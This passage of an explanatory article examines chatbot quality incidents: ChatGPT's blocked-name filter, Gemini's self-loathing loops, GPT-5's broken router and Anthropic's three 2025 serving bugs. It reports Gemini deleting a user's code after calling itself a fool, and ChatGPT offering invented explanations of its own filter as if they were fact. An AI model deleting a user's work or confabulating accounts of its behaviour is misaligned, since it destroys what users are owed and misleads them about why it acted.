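Luccioni warned that people who treat chatbots like humans trust them more and become complacent about their errors. Popular Science also cautioned against explaining chatbots' behavior in human terms, but suggested that the cause is often a model's training data or architecture, neither of which caused this outage.

In *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declined to guess at the cause, but he called the outage a "wakeup call" about generative AI. He described it as "a kind of alchemy" that had never been stable, and asked for technology that was easier to understand and debug. The outage is weak evidence for his view. Seven minutes after announcing its investigation, OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem, and faulty kernels are ordinary software bugs that engineers can find and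 correct. Marcus's complaint applies better to unwanted behavior that comes from a model's weights, where there is no faulty line of code to repair. VentureBeat worried about whether businesses could rely on ChatGPT for safety-critical work in fields such as medicine and transportation. In such work, a wrong answer is equally dangerous whether it comes from a faulty kernel or from the model itself.

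## A blocked name, a self-reproaching Gemini and a broken GPT-5 router

People who saw ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 could tell that something had broken. This was much less clear in three later incidents, when a chatbot seemed to censor a name, despair over its work, or be less intelligent than the model it replaced.

### The name that stopped ChatGPT

Over a weekend in late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the app displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, even when the question was harmless. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result.

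Many people have this name, so users had to guess which David Mayer was responsible. Five threads appeared on Reddit's conspiracy forum, where many posters settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that antisemitic conspiracy theories have long targeted. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports a more sober guess, that someone had demanded the removal of his name under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ZME Science reports that de Rothschild told the Guardian he had made no such request. It also notes that ChatGPTifreely discussed "David de Rothschild".

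Another candidate was a theater historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. A Chechen militant on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and as a result the historian had trouble with travel and payments for years. OpenAI would not say whether he had anything to do with the block, according to a New York Times report reprinted as Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*

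OpenAI's explanation was that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" for privacy protection. By Tuesday, ChatGPT could write it again.

The tool was evidently a filter in the product layer. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a paper on how people might remove false statements about themselves from chatbots, describes the simplest kind, which looks for exact matches with full names on a list. OpenAI has not explained how its filter worked, but roughly, a filter on the model's answers would compare the text with the list as the model produced it token by token and the app displayed it. "David" alone would not trigger the filter, but once "Mayer" followed, the text would match an entry, and the app would cut off the answer and show an error message. The experiment with the reversed name suggests that OpenAI's filter did check answers, because the name would have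 appeared in its normal order only in the answer.

It was natural to mistake the error message for a refusal by the model because it was in the first person. A model generates refusals token by token, like any other answer, so their wording varies. They often include a reason, and the user can reply. The error message always had the same wording, and the user could not continue the chat after it appeared.

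Willison gives better evidence in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noting that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who sent requests to OpenAI's models from their own software had no trouble with the names. If OpenAI had trained its models to avoid the names, these developers would probably have noticed too.

### Why other names stayed blocked

At least five other names caused the same error and kept causing it after OpenAI fixed "David Mayer". They were Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

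In 2023 ChatGPT claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, was among those found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers say he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). He threatened to sue OpenAI. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* recalls that about a month later, a year and a half before the fuss over David Mayer, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT broke on "Brian Hood". Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete its data on him.

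The model has no file on Brian Hood that an engineer could edit, because its statements about him come from the same weights as everything else it writes. This helps explain why his whole name was blocked instead of one false statement being corrected. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), from the privacy group noyb, describes this problem. A public figure had asked OpenAI to correct his date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not, and that it could block the date only by blocking all information about him.

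*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* discusses two alternatives to a name filter. A system prompt listing people the model should not mention would not be foolproof, and further training would make the model less useful for many other tasks. A filter that matches names takes little compute and reliably blocks the exact name, but it is crude and also blocks everyone else who has that name.

Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote that the filter dated from April 2023 and began with Hood's case. Techdirt objected that he was only speculating like everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this one. OpenAI's silence is not strong evidence, and the early report about Hood's name supports him better. But Hood's case does not explain why the filter included Zittrain, a Harvard professor who says he never asked for a block, and nobody has found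 a clear reason for Faber, a television journalist. 404 Media tested the idea that the names came from the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain, but the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit caused no errors.

Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, wrote that ChatGPT had failed on his name for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him. He thought OpenAI's system shut people out when it had made an expensive mistake about them. He saw no "dark corporate conspiracy" in this, but found it possibly more disturbing than one.

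The users who suspected a legal demand were therefore probably right about some of the names. For David Mayer, the only evidence that the entry was a mistake is OpenAI's statement, which the company could also have issued if it had blocked the name deliberately and changed its mind after the publicity. OpenAI did not say which David Mayer the tool had flagged, when, or whether a person had approved it.

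Some people asked ChatGPT itself for an explanation. Its reply to The Independent listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", or its filters, as possible causes. Its reply to the New York Times said that it wasn't sure what had happened and could normally mention any name. A model has no record of what an external filter has done unless the record is in its input. Without one, it can only generate a plausible explanation. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that models often present such explanations as fact, which can mislead users about why a model behaved as it did.

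### "I am a disgrace"

In June 2025, a user of Google's chatbot Gemini posted a screenshot in which it called itself a fool that had made too many mistakes to be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code it had written, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025). The best-known example followed by early August, when Gemini had repeatedly failed to fix a programming error for a Reddit user. PC Gamer reports that Gemini predicted its own "complete and total mental breakdown" and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

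Many people read this as distress, or at least as personality. Windows Central reported that one user called it the most human thing they had seen an AI do, and that others suggested encouragement might help. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) reproduces a June post by a user who thought Gemini was "torturing itself" and had begun to worry about AI welfare.

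Logan Kilpatrick, who had denied the throttling rumors on OpenAI's behalf in 2023 and now managed products at Google, replied on August 7. He called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" that Google was working to fix, and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". TechRadar noted that Google did not explain the bug further.

### How repetition feeds on itself

An infinite loop is a good explanation for the 86 repetitions. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each repetition of a sentence made a language model more likely to write it again. For sentences that were likely to begin with, the probability came close to its maximum after a few repetitions.

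The same kind of feedback probably made ChatGPT's gibberish worse as an answer went on. Once a sentence has appeared three times in a row, a fourth looks likely. People seldom talk like that, but *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) points out that training text often contains a lot of repetition. It also argues that more than one mechanism inside a model can keep a repetition going.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that after writing "I am a disgrace" once, a model has a 20% chance of writing it again. If the chance stayed at 20%, about three of every 10,000 such answers would contain five more repetitions in a row. But if each repetition halved the chance of writing anything else, from 80% to 40%, then 20%, then 10% and so on, about 8% of the answers would repeat the sentence until the software cut them off.

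The experiments in *Learning to Break the Loop* mainly concern software that always picks the most likely continuation. Chatbots usually sample instead, which gives the model a chance to escape the loop at every step. But once another repetition has a probability of 99.9%, sampling will rarely produce anything else.

Gemini's answer seems to have got stuck gradually. Before it began repeating lines exactly, it repeated the phrase "I am a disgrace to" with a different ending each time. Each new line made the phrase more likely to recur, and the endings named larger and larger things until they reached all possible universes and nothing larger was left.

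*LoopGuard* (2026) also describes loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape, and proposes to break them by changing the server's cache while the model is writing. Engineers can therefore stop a loop by changing the serving software, even if the tendency to loop lies in the model. So if Google had fixed Gemini this way, the fix would not prove that the serving software had caused the problem.

### What kind of bug?

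The loop explains why Gemini did not stop, but not why it began to insult itself. Calling the problem a "bug" does not explain this either, because software developers use the word for almost any unwanted behavior. It can mean an error in the serving code, like the faulty kernels behind ChatGPT's gibberish, or a behavior the model learned in training. When GPT-4 became "lazy" in 2023, a product manager at OpenAI called that a bug too, and OpenAI addressed it with a new model.

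Running the same weights on healthy servers removes a serving fault but not a trained tendency, which is in the weights themselves.

The best evidence for a trained tendency comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which tested nine models, including Gemini and its open-weight relative Gemma. The tasks included number puzzles with no solution, and the researchers told the model it was wrong after every answer, for up to eight turns. Another model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose with repeated rejection, from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. A programming assistant faces similar rejection when its fixes keep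 failing.

To find the origin of the behavior, the researchers then compared Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to be chatbots. They gave each one the beginning of an answer and let it continue. The three base versions expressed similar amounts of frustration. The later training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When the beginning was neutral, the finished Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo.

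Finally, the researchers trained Gemma a little further on 280 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the calm answer in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Because a small change to the weights almost removed the behavior, a serving fault is very unlikely to have caused it in Gemma. But when the researchers gave the retrained model the beginning of an extremely distressed answer, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

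The evidence about Gemini is less direct. Soligo and colleagues had no access to its weights or its base version, so they could not repeat these experiments on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell into spirals of self-criticism in their tests, but it did not become incoherent as Gemma did. All three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and Anthropic's model did well in the comparison. That is a reason for others to repeat the work, which they can do because Gemma's weights are public.

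Gemini has also reproached itself without having failed a task. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), researchers questioned models as a therapist would a client. Gemini described part of its training as having "Strict Parents", and wrote of perfectionism and a fear of replacement. No prompt had called it anxious or ashamed. These answers are further evidence of a tendency in the model, but not a reliable account of how Google trained it or what it feels. When a journalist from Android Authority asked Gemini about its self-critical answers, it replied that it was "an AI without feelings or a sense of self". Soligo and colleagues leave open whether distressed outputs reflect internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing.

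Kilpatrick may still have accurately described what his engineers were fixing. Gemini may also have produced many dull loops, such as one line of code repeated, that nobody bothered to share. But a loop isn't needed to explain the June answer in which Gemini called itself a fool and deleted its files. Most likely, training had made Gemini prone to self-criticism, repeated failure brought this out, and in some answers the usual tendency of language models to repeat themselves turned it into a loop. A serving fault could have made the loops more common, but Google has published no evidence that one did.

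### GPT-5 without its router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the same day as Kilpatrick's post. ChatGPT users had previously chosen a model from a long menu that Altman disliked. According to AiNews, GPT-5 had a router that was supposed to determine whether a question needed a quick answer or more thought. VentureBeat lists four variants the router could choose from, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems.

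Some users quickly concluded that GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o. In a Reddit Q&A the next day, several told Altman that it felt "dumber" and pleaded for GPT-4o's return, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025). High expectations probably made the reaction worse. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) notes that OpenAI had long promised great things, and that GPT-5's greatest strength, programming, was unlikely to produce examples that spread online.

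Altman also blamed the "autoswitcher", the part that chooses between models. He said it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". On Reddit he called the failure a "sev", engineers' slang for a serious incident.

He did not say where the questions went in the meantime, but many hard ones presumably went to a fast model. As an invented example, suppose the fast model answers 60% of hard questions correctly and the reasoning model 90%, while both answer 95% of easy ones correctly. Without any change to either model's weights, the failure would lower the success rate from 93.5% to 84.5% for someone who asks three hard questions in every ten, and from 90% to 60% for someone who tries out a new model only on difficult puzzles.

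If Altman's account is right, this was a serving fault, because serving includes routing. Misrouting also affected some Claude users that month. A switch to another model can also be deliberate, such as when a safeguard redirects a sensitive request, so a weaker answer alone does not show that a router has failed.

The users who called GPT-5 worse were partly right. OpenAI used one name for the router and the models behind it, and on the first day the product as a whole performed worse than intended. But these users were wrong to draw conclusions about a reasoning model that their questions may never have reached.

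Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the point at which the router switches models, so that people would get the right model more often. This suggests that the router had sent some questions to the wrong model even while it was working. The headline of Goldman (2025), *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, attributes the anger to the router itself.

Altman also said that OpenAI would double the GPT-5 usage limits for subscribers to its paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, and let them keep using GPT-4o (Willison, 2025). The return of GPT-4o suggests that some people preferred the old model for reasons other than the broken router, since repairing the router would otherwise have been enough.

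Altman did not say when the failure started or ended, or estimate how many answers it affected. Asking the same hard questions on launch day and again two days later would not have measured its effect, because by then OpenAI had both repaired the router and begun to adjust the decision boundary, and either change could have improved the answers. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking by hand. A user who got a poor answer could then at least check whether it had come from the reasoning model before deciding that the model was bad.

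## The three serving bugs in Claude, August–September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude to the wrong servers. Two more serving bugs followed in late August, and all three made Claude's answers worse at the same time for about a week. Many users suspected that Anthropic was lowering Claude's quality to save money.

Anthropic published the full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on September 17. It is far more detailed than OpenAI's seven-sentence account of the ChatGPT gibberish.

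The faults affected different models. Anthropic sells Claude in three sizes, which from small to large are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Customers can reach them through Anthropic's own apps and its API (the interface through which other software sends requests), or through two outside cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. This timeline combines the postmortem with the notices on Anthropic's status page:

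| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | About 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 start going to the wrong servers |
| August 12 | The misrouting reaches Amazon Bedrock |
| August 25 | A misconfiguration on TPU servers starts to corrupt answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| August 25 or 26 | New code for choosing tokens triggers a compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and probably other models |
| August 28 | Anthropic rolls back the faulty software for Opus 4.1 |
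| August 29 | A routine load-balancing change sends more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic acknowledges the Opus fault |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic rolls back the misconfiguration for Sonnet 4 |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and rolls back the new token code for Haiku 3.5 |
| September 9 | The status page lists two more faults and denies deliberate degradation |
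| September 12 | Anthropic rolls back the token code for Opus 3 |
| September 16 | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| September 17 | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |
| September 18 | The routing fix is complete on Bedrock |

The dates in the postmortem and in Anthropic's notices do not quite agree. The postmortem itself gives both August 25 and August 26 for the new token code. It also gives August 28 as the end of the trouble with Opus 4, but a notice preserved in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) shows that Anthropic was still rolling back Opus 4 on August 29. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the routing fault as over since September 4, but engineers did not finish installing the fix until September 16. Customers who complained of poor answers from Sonnet 4 in the second week of September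 may therefore still have been affected by the fault.

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. From August 5, some ordinary short requests were sent to these servers and got worse answers.

Anthropic does not explain why a server configured for long texts would do badly with short ones. Some open models have a known weakness of this kind. A model tracks the order of its tokens by their positions, and one common way to prepare it for long texts is to rescale those positions by a fixed factor. If the software applies that factor to every request, answers to short requests can get worse. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed instead that the long-context servers ran a version of the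 model with somewhat different training. If so, the misrouted users got answers from different weights, though nobody at Anthropic had decided to give them another model. Either way, Claude no longer ran on the "identical servers" that Jason Clinton had described in 2024.

The fault stayed small for more than three weeks. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none gets too many. The change sent many more short requests to the long-context servers.

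Misrouting was much rarer on the outside cloud services. On Bedrock, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. On Vertex AI, the share was below 0.0004% between August 27 and September 16. Anthropic fixed the routing logic so that short and long requests went to the right groups of servers.

### From 0.8% of requests to 30% of users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests because a programmer who works with Claude Code all day sends many requests, and a single misrouted one was enough to include that person in the 30%.

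Routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, the follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Providers often do this because that server may still have the conversation in its cache. If each request had instead had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

Sticky routing by itself reduces the number of people affected. Suppose 1,000 users each have five conversations of 20 requests, and 800 of the 100,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If the system chose a server for each request, about 550 users would get at least one bad answer, usually one or two. If it chose once per conversation, only about 39 users would be affected, but each would get about 20.

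The 30% must therefore come from repeated use together with the increase after August 29. At the rate of the worst hour, someone who started two conversations had a 29% chance of having at least one sent to a wrong server. If the average over the following days was 4% (an invented figure, since Anthropic gives none), someone who started nine conversations would have had a 31% chance.

Anthropic did not publish how many bad answers these users received. In its figure, someone who got one mediocre reply counts the same as someone who spent an afternoon on the wrong server. Sticky routing also explains why users' reports conflicted. Someone on a healthy server could work for hours without noticing a problem, while a colleague with the same subscription found Claude useless.

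### Thai words in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English saw the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" ("hello") in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters or obvious syntax errors in code.

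This is the kind of fault in the kettle example, where a wrong score of 6 made a Thai word the most likely continuation.

According to the postmortem, the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. For Opus 4.1, the notice gives a period from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28, which Willison (2025) calculated as 56.5 hours. The notice listed "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code" but did not mention foreign characters. It attributed the problems to a rollout of the inference stack, the software that runs the models.

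Anthropic has not said how often the wrong tokens appeared. Programmers probably met them most often simply because Claude Code writes so much text.

After rolling back the change, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A program can easily detect a Thai letter in an English answer, but this test would not catch a wrong English word or a misplaced bracket, which the same fault could also produce.

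### How the most probable token disappeared

The most complicated bug began with a repair to Anthropic's TPU servers. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which they should always choose that token. Engineers installed a workaround and later looked for the cause.

They traced it to a mismatch in precision. Claude computes the probabilities of the next token as 16-bit numbers, in a format called bf16 that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. The XLA compiler can therefore speed up a program by leaving some steps in 32 bits. The setting *xla_allow_excess_precision*, which is on by default, permits this.

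Extra digits are normally harmless or even helpful, but they cause trouble when two steps need the same number and only one of them has the extra digits. In the kettle example, the probability of "kettle" is 0.8756 in 32 bits, but the closest bf16 number is 0.875. Suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.8756, and the next keeps only tokens that reach this value but reads the 16-bit version. "Kettle" is then 0.0006 below the cutoff and gets dropped. Claude's actual code is more complicated, but its steps also differed on which token was the most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from the candidates.

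On August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers merged a change that included a short program reproducing this problem. The program showed that the compiler had behaved as the setting allows, so the December problem was not a compiler bug. Two weeks later, the engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed.

The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens. Finding them exactly takes time, especially when the model is spread across dozens of chips that each hold part of the list. The approximate version is faster because it allows errors among the least likely candidates. Roughly, it divides the tokens into groups and keeps the most probable one in each. It may miss a good token that shares a group with a better one, but if it works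 properly it cannot miss the most probable token overall. On Anthropic's TPUs, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Claude also uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, and drops the rest. The kettle example shows what happens to this filter when the best candidate is missing:

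| Token | Probability | After top-p at 99% | With "kettle" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 87.6% | 88.1% | 0% |
| tank | 11.8% | 11.9% | 95.3% |
| Thai word | 0.6% | 0% | 4.7% |

On a healthy server, "kettle" and "tank" together exceed 99%, so the filter removes the Thai word. Without "kettle", the chance of "tank" rises from 12% to about 95%, which is still below 99%, so the filter keeps the Thai word. In a real vocabulary, most of the remaining probability would go to other English words. The result would usually be a fluent answer with an occasional second-best word, which a reader would take for the model's own mistake. In code, that word might be the wrong variable name.

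Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. Users' reports about Opus 3 then proved to fit the same pattern, and Anthropic rolled back the code for that model on September 12. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too, as a precaution. Bedrock and Vertex AI were again unaffected.

For the permanent fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which had become much more efficient, and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision. It accepted a small loss of efficiency from these changes. It also worked with Google's compiler engineers to correct approximate top-k.

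### A bug that comes and goes

The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. One reason was batch size, which depends on what other customers are doing at that moment. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

Such bugs are hard to find because they often disappear when engineers try to inspect them, according to Google compiler engineers Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) in *XLA from the Trenches*. XLA merges many operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never leave the chip's fastest memory. To see those results, an engineer normally has to split the kernel, which changes how the compiler arranges the whole calculation.

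One of their cases involves the same kind of skipped rounding as Claude's December problem. A program was supposed to round numbers to 16 bits and subtract the results from the originals to measure the rounding error, but the compiler skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 differences came out as zero. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the chip had to store the intermediate numbers in 16 bits, which restored the rounding and made the answers correct. The team eventually built a tool that pauses the chip and reads the numbers in place.

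Cano and colleagues also found a different top-k bug that appeared with small batches. The compiler arranged 1,024 items in 8 rows of 128 and then had to recover each item's original number. Counting from zero, the item in row 3 and column 5 is number 3 × 128 + 5 = 389. The faulty code found the right item but computed its number as 3 + 5 × 8 = 43. In a chatbot, where these numbers represent tokens, such a mistake would replace a sensible word with an unrelated one.

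By November 2026, the team had resolved more than 142 bugs in the TPU compiler, most of which had produced wrong numbers without an error message. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, since the compiler had many other silent errors like the one in top-k.

### Why it took weeks to find the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the new version by hand and deployed it to a small "canary" group first. None of this caught the decline that users were reporting.

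Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude Code writes a bad line, runs the program and gets an error message, it can correct the line. An evaluation that checks only whether the finished program works would count this as a success, even though a user watching the session would find the assistant clumsy.

The evaluations were also too noisy, and the misrouting was very rare at first. If a model normally solves 80% of a test's tasks and misrouting makes 0.8% of its requests fail, its score falls only to 79.4%. Detecting such a small drop takes a very large test. Even a test that large cannot detect misrouting if its requests don't pass through the production load balancer.

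Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the answers people were complaining about.

The bugs also made each other harder to identify. They produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and from August 25 a Sonnet 4 user could have encountered the misrouting, the corrupted tokens and possibly the top-k bug in the same week. Engineers saw what looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Complaints about the bugs arrived among complaints about general unreliability. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

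The surge of complaints on August 29 was the best clue, but Anthropic did not immediately connect it with that day's load-balancing change. It had no good way to match complaints with recent changes, and this change looked too ordinary to suspect.

Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. The postmortem partly supports his doubt, because two of the three bugs occurred only on TPUs, but the third, the misrouting, was unrelated to the type of chip.

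Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, and Anthropic's planned remedies relied mainly on more evaluations. A check that the most probable token is always among the candidates would be simple to write, but it might have missed this bug, which occurred only with particular batch sizes and neighboring operations. Google runs nearly 200,000 test cases on its compiler, according to Cano and colleagues, and silent errors still get through. But a simple check run repeatedly on live servers, with whatever batches were running, would have had a good chance of catching this bug.

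Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on its production systems and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. On November 3, a new fault degraded a small fraction of answers from Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic had a fix in place after about 20 hours (IsDown, *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5*, 2025). That was much faster than in August, but the notice does not give the cause, and the fault may have been easier to detect.

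### The denial and the doubts

In its September 9 notice, Anthropic said that it never intentionally lowered quality because of demand or other factors. In its postmortem that month, as quoted by Willison, the company wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and said that the reported problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone".

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, users had speculated since late August that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly swapped the model. A developer's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), responded to the September 9 notice with "No, we weren't imagining it."

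That notice gave dates but no causes, so people proposed their own explanations in *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), an online discussion. One was certain that Anthropic had degraded Claude on purpose because Claude Code had become too popular to serve at full quality. Another suspected overly loose checking in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. Two others came closer to the actual causes. One guessed at floating-point arithmetic, where the precision mismatch arose, and the other mentioned requests going to the wrong model.

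Anthropic's August 29 notice had made the suspicion worse by saying that the company often made changes to improve "the efficiency and throughput of our models", always intending to keep the same quality. One participant took this as an admission that the company regularly tampered with its models. Willison answered that a provider can make its serving software more efficient without changing the weights, as long as the output stays equally good. He added that Anthropic had clearly failed to maintain quality lately but was treating the failures as bugs.

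People who blamed cost-cutting were partly right. A performance optimization caused the corrupted tokens, and Anthropic used approximate top-k only because it was faster than the exact version. Like every provider, Anthropic had accepted some risk to quality for speed. There is no evidence that it knew the answers were getting worse and left them that way to save money.

People who thought Claude got worse at busy times could have been right even if Anthropic's denial that it deliberately lowered quality was true. The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes change with the number of requests, so quality could have varied with the time of day. Anthropic published no hourly figures for this bug, so its data don't show whether this happened.

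The word "alone" in Anthropic's statement is harder to defend. None of the three faults affected Opus 4.1 before August 25, so earlier complaints about that model must have had other causes. Some users were also angry about new weekly usage limits. Opus 4.1 came out on August 5, the day the misrouting began. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Reddit posts about Anthropic's models before and after that release. The share of negative posts rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the share describing a decline in performance rose by 6.8. They attribute the change to both the faults and the limits, which Anthropic announced two weeks before the release and introduced three weeks after it.

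Their examples also show that an explanation could achieve little by then. As soon as Opus 4.1 was out, one person advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic made it worse. Another still saw poor answers after Anthropic had declared the incidents over, and found the company's denial more worrying than the bug. That person may have been describing a real fault, since the routing fix wasn't complete until September 16.

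### What outsiders could check

The top-k bug is the easiest part of the account to verify. Anthropic published a short program that reproduces it and noted that the same code gives correct results on ordinary processors. Anyone with access to a TPU and the compiler version of the time could make the comparison. Google's engineers, who maintain the compiler, would have had reason to object if Anthropic had blamed it unfairly. Cano and colleagues instead cite the postmortem when they warn that compiler bugs can make live services give worse answers.

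Outsiders can also confirm some of the symptoms and dates. Users could save answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the status notices predate the postmortem, so Anthropic could not have written them to match its later explanation.

Only Anthropic has the routing records behind the 0.8%, 16% and 30% figures, so outsiders can't check them. The company gave no rates for the corrupted tokens or the top-k bug, and it never said how much worse the answers from the long-context servers were. The effect of a misrouted request could have ranged from a slightly weaker paragraph to hours of lost work. Kellogg appreciated the details but called them "the minimum level of transparency" and thought customers deserved more.

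Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's intentions directly. The technical account makes deliberate degradation less likely, because the faults are specific and partly reproducible, and they would be poor ways to save money. Two examples are putting Thai greetings into English answers and sending short requests to servers built for very long ones. But this reasoning covers only the three faults that Anthropic disclosed, and does not rule out some other change that nobody outside the company knows about.

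While the faults lasted, customers had a better test in comparing Anthropic's API with an outside cloud service. Vertex AI sold the same models but had almost no misrouting and neither of the TPU faults. In the last week of August, a customer could have sent several hundred identical prompts to Sonnet 4 through each service, with the same settings and no system prompt. If Thai characters had appeared only in the answers from Anthropic's API, the customer would have had good evidence of a serving fault two weeks before Anthropic explained it.

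## OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex, October 2025

Five weeks after Anthropic explained its three serving bugs, OpenAI began looking for faults in Codex, its AI agent for writing software. Codex reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands to test the result. People use it on the web, inside a code editor, or through the Codex CLI, a program that runs in a text window on their own computer.

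Complaints had increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for programming. One user started a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*. This user had used the web version since its first day and thought it outstanding until mid-September. Since then, the user wrote, about two-thirds of tasks had hung or ended with "I could not do this task", and most of the usage allowance had gone to cleaning up Codex's mistakes. The user wanted OpenAI to go back to the Codex of late August. Another user reported that Codex could hang for 15 minutes when changing one styling rule on a web page.

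A task that hangs, a badly written program and a tighter usage limit may have different causes. Most users who reported problems had not said which version and model they were using, how Codex failed or how large their projects were. Someone for whom Codex worked very well later asked them for these details.

### How the team investigated

OpenAI's staff had not noticed a decline when using Codex themselves, and the main product figures did not show one. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, says the team nevertheless assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full time. The team announced its plan on Friday, October 24. From Monday, October 27, a squad worked only on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one, until the team published its report on Friday, October 31.

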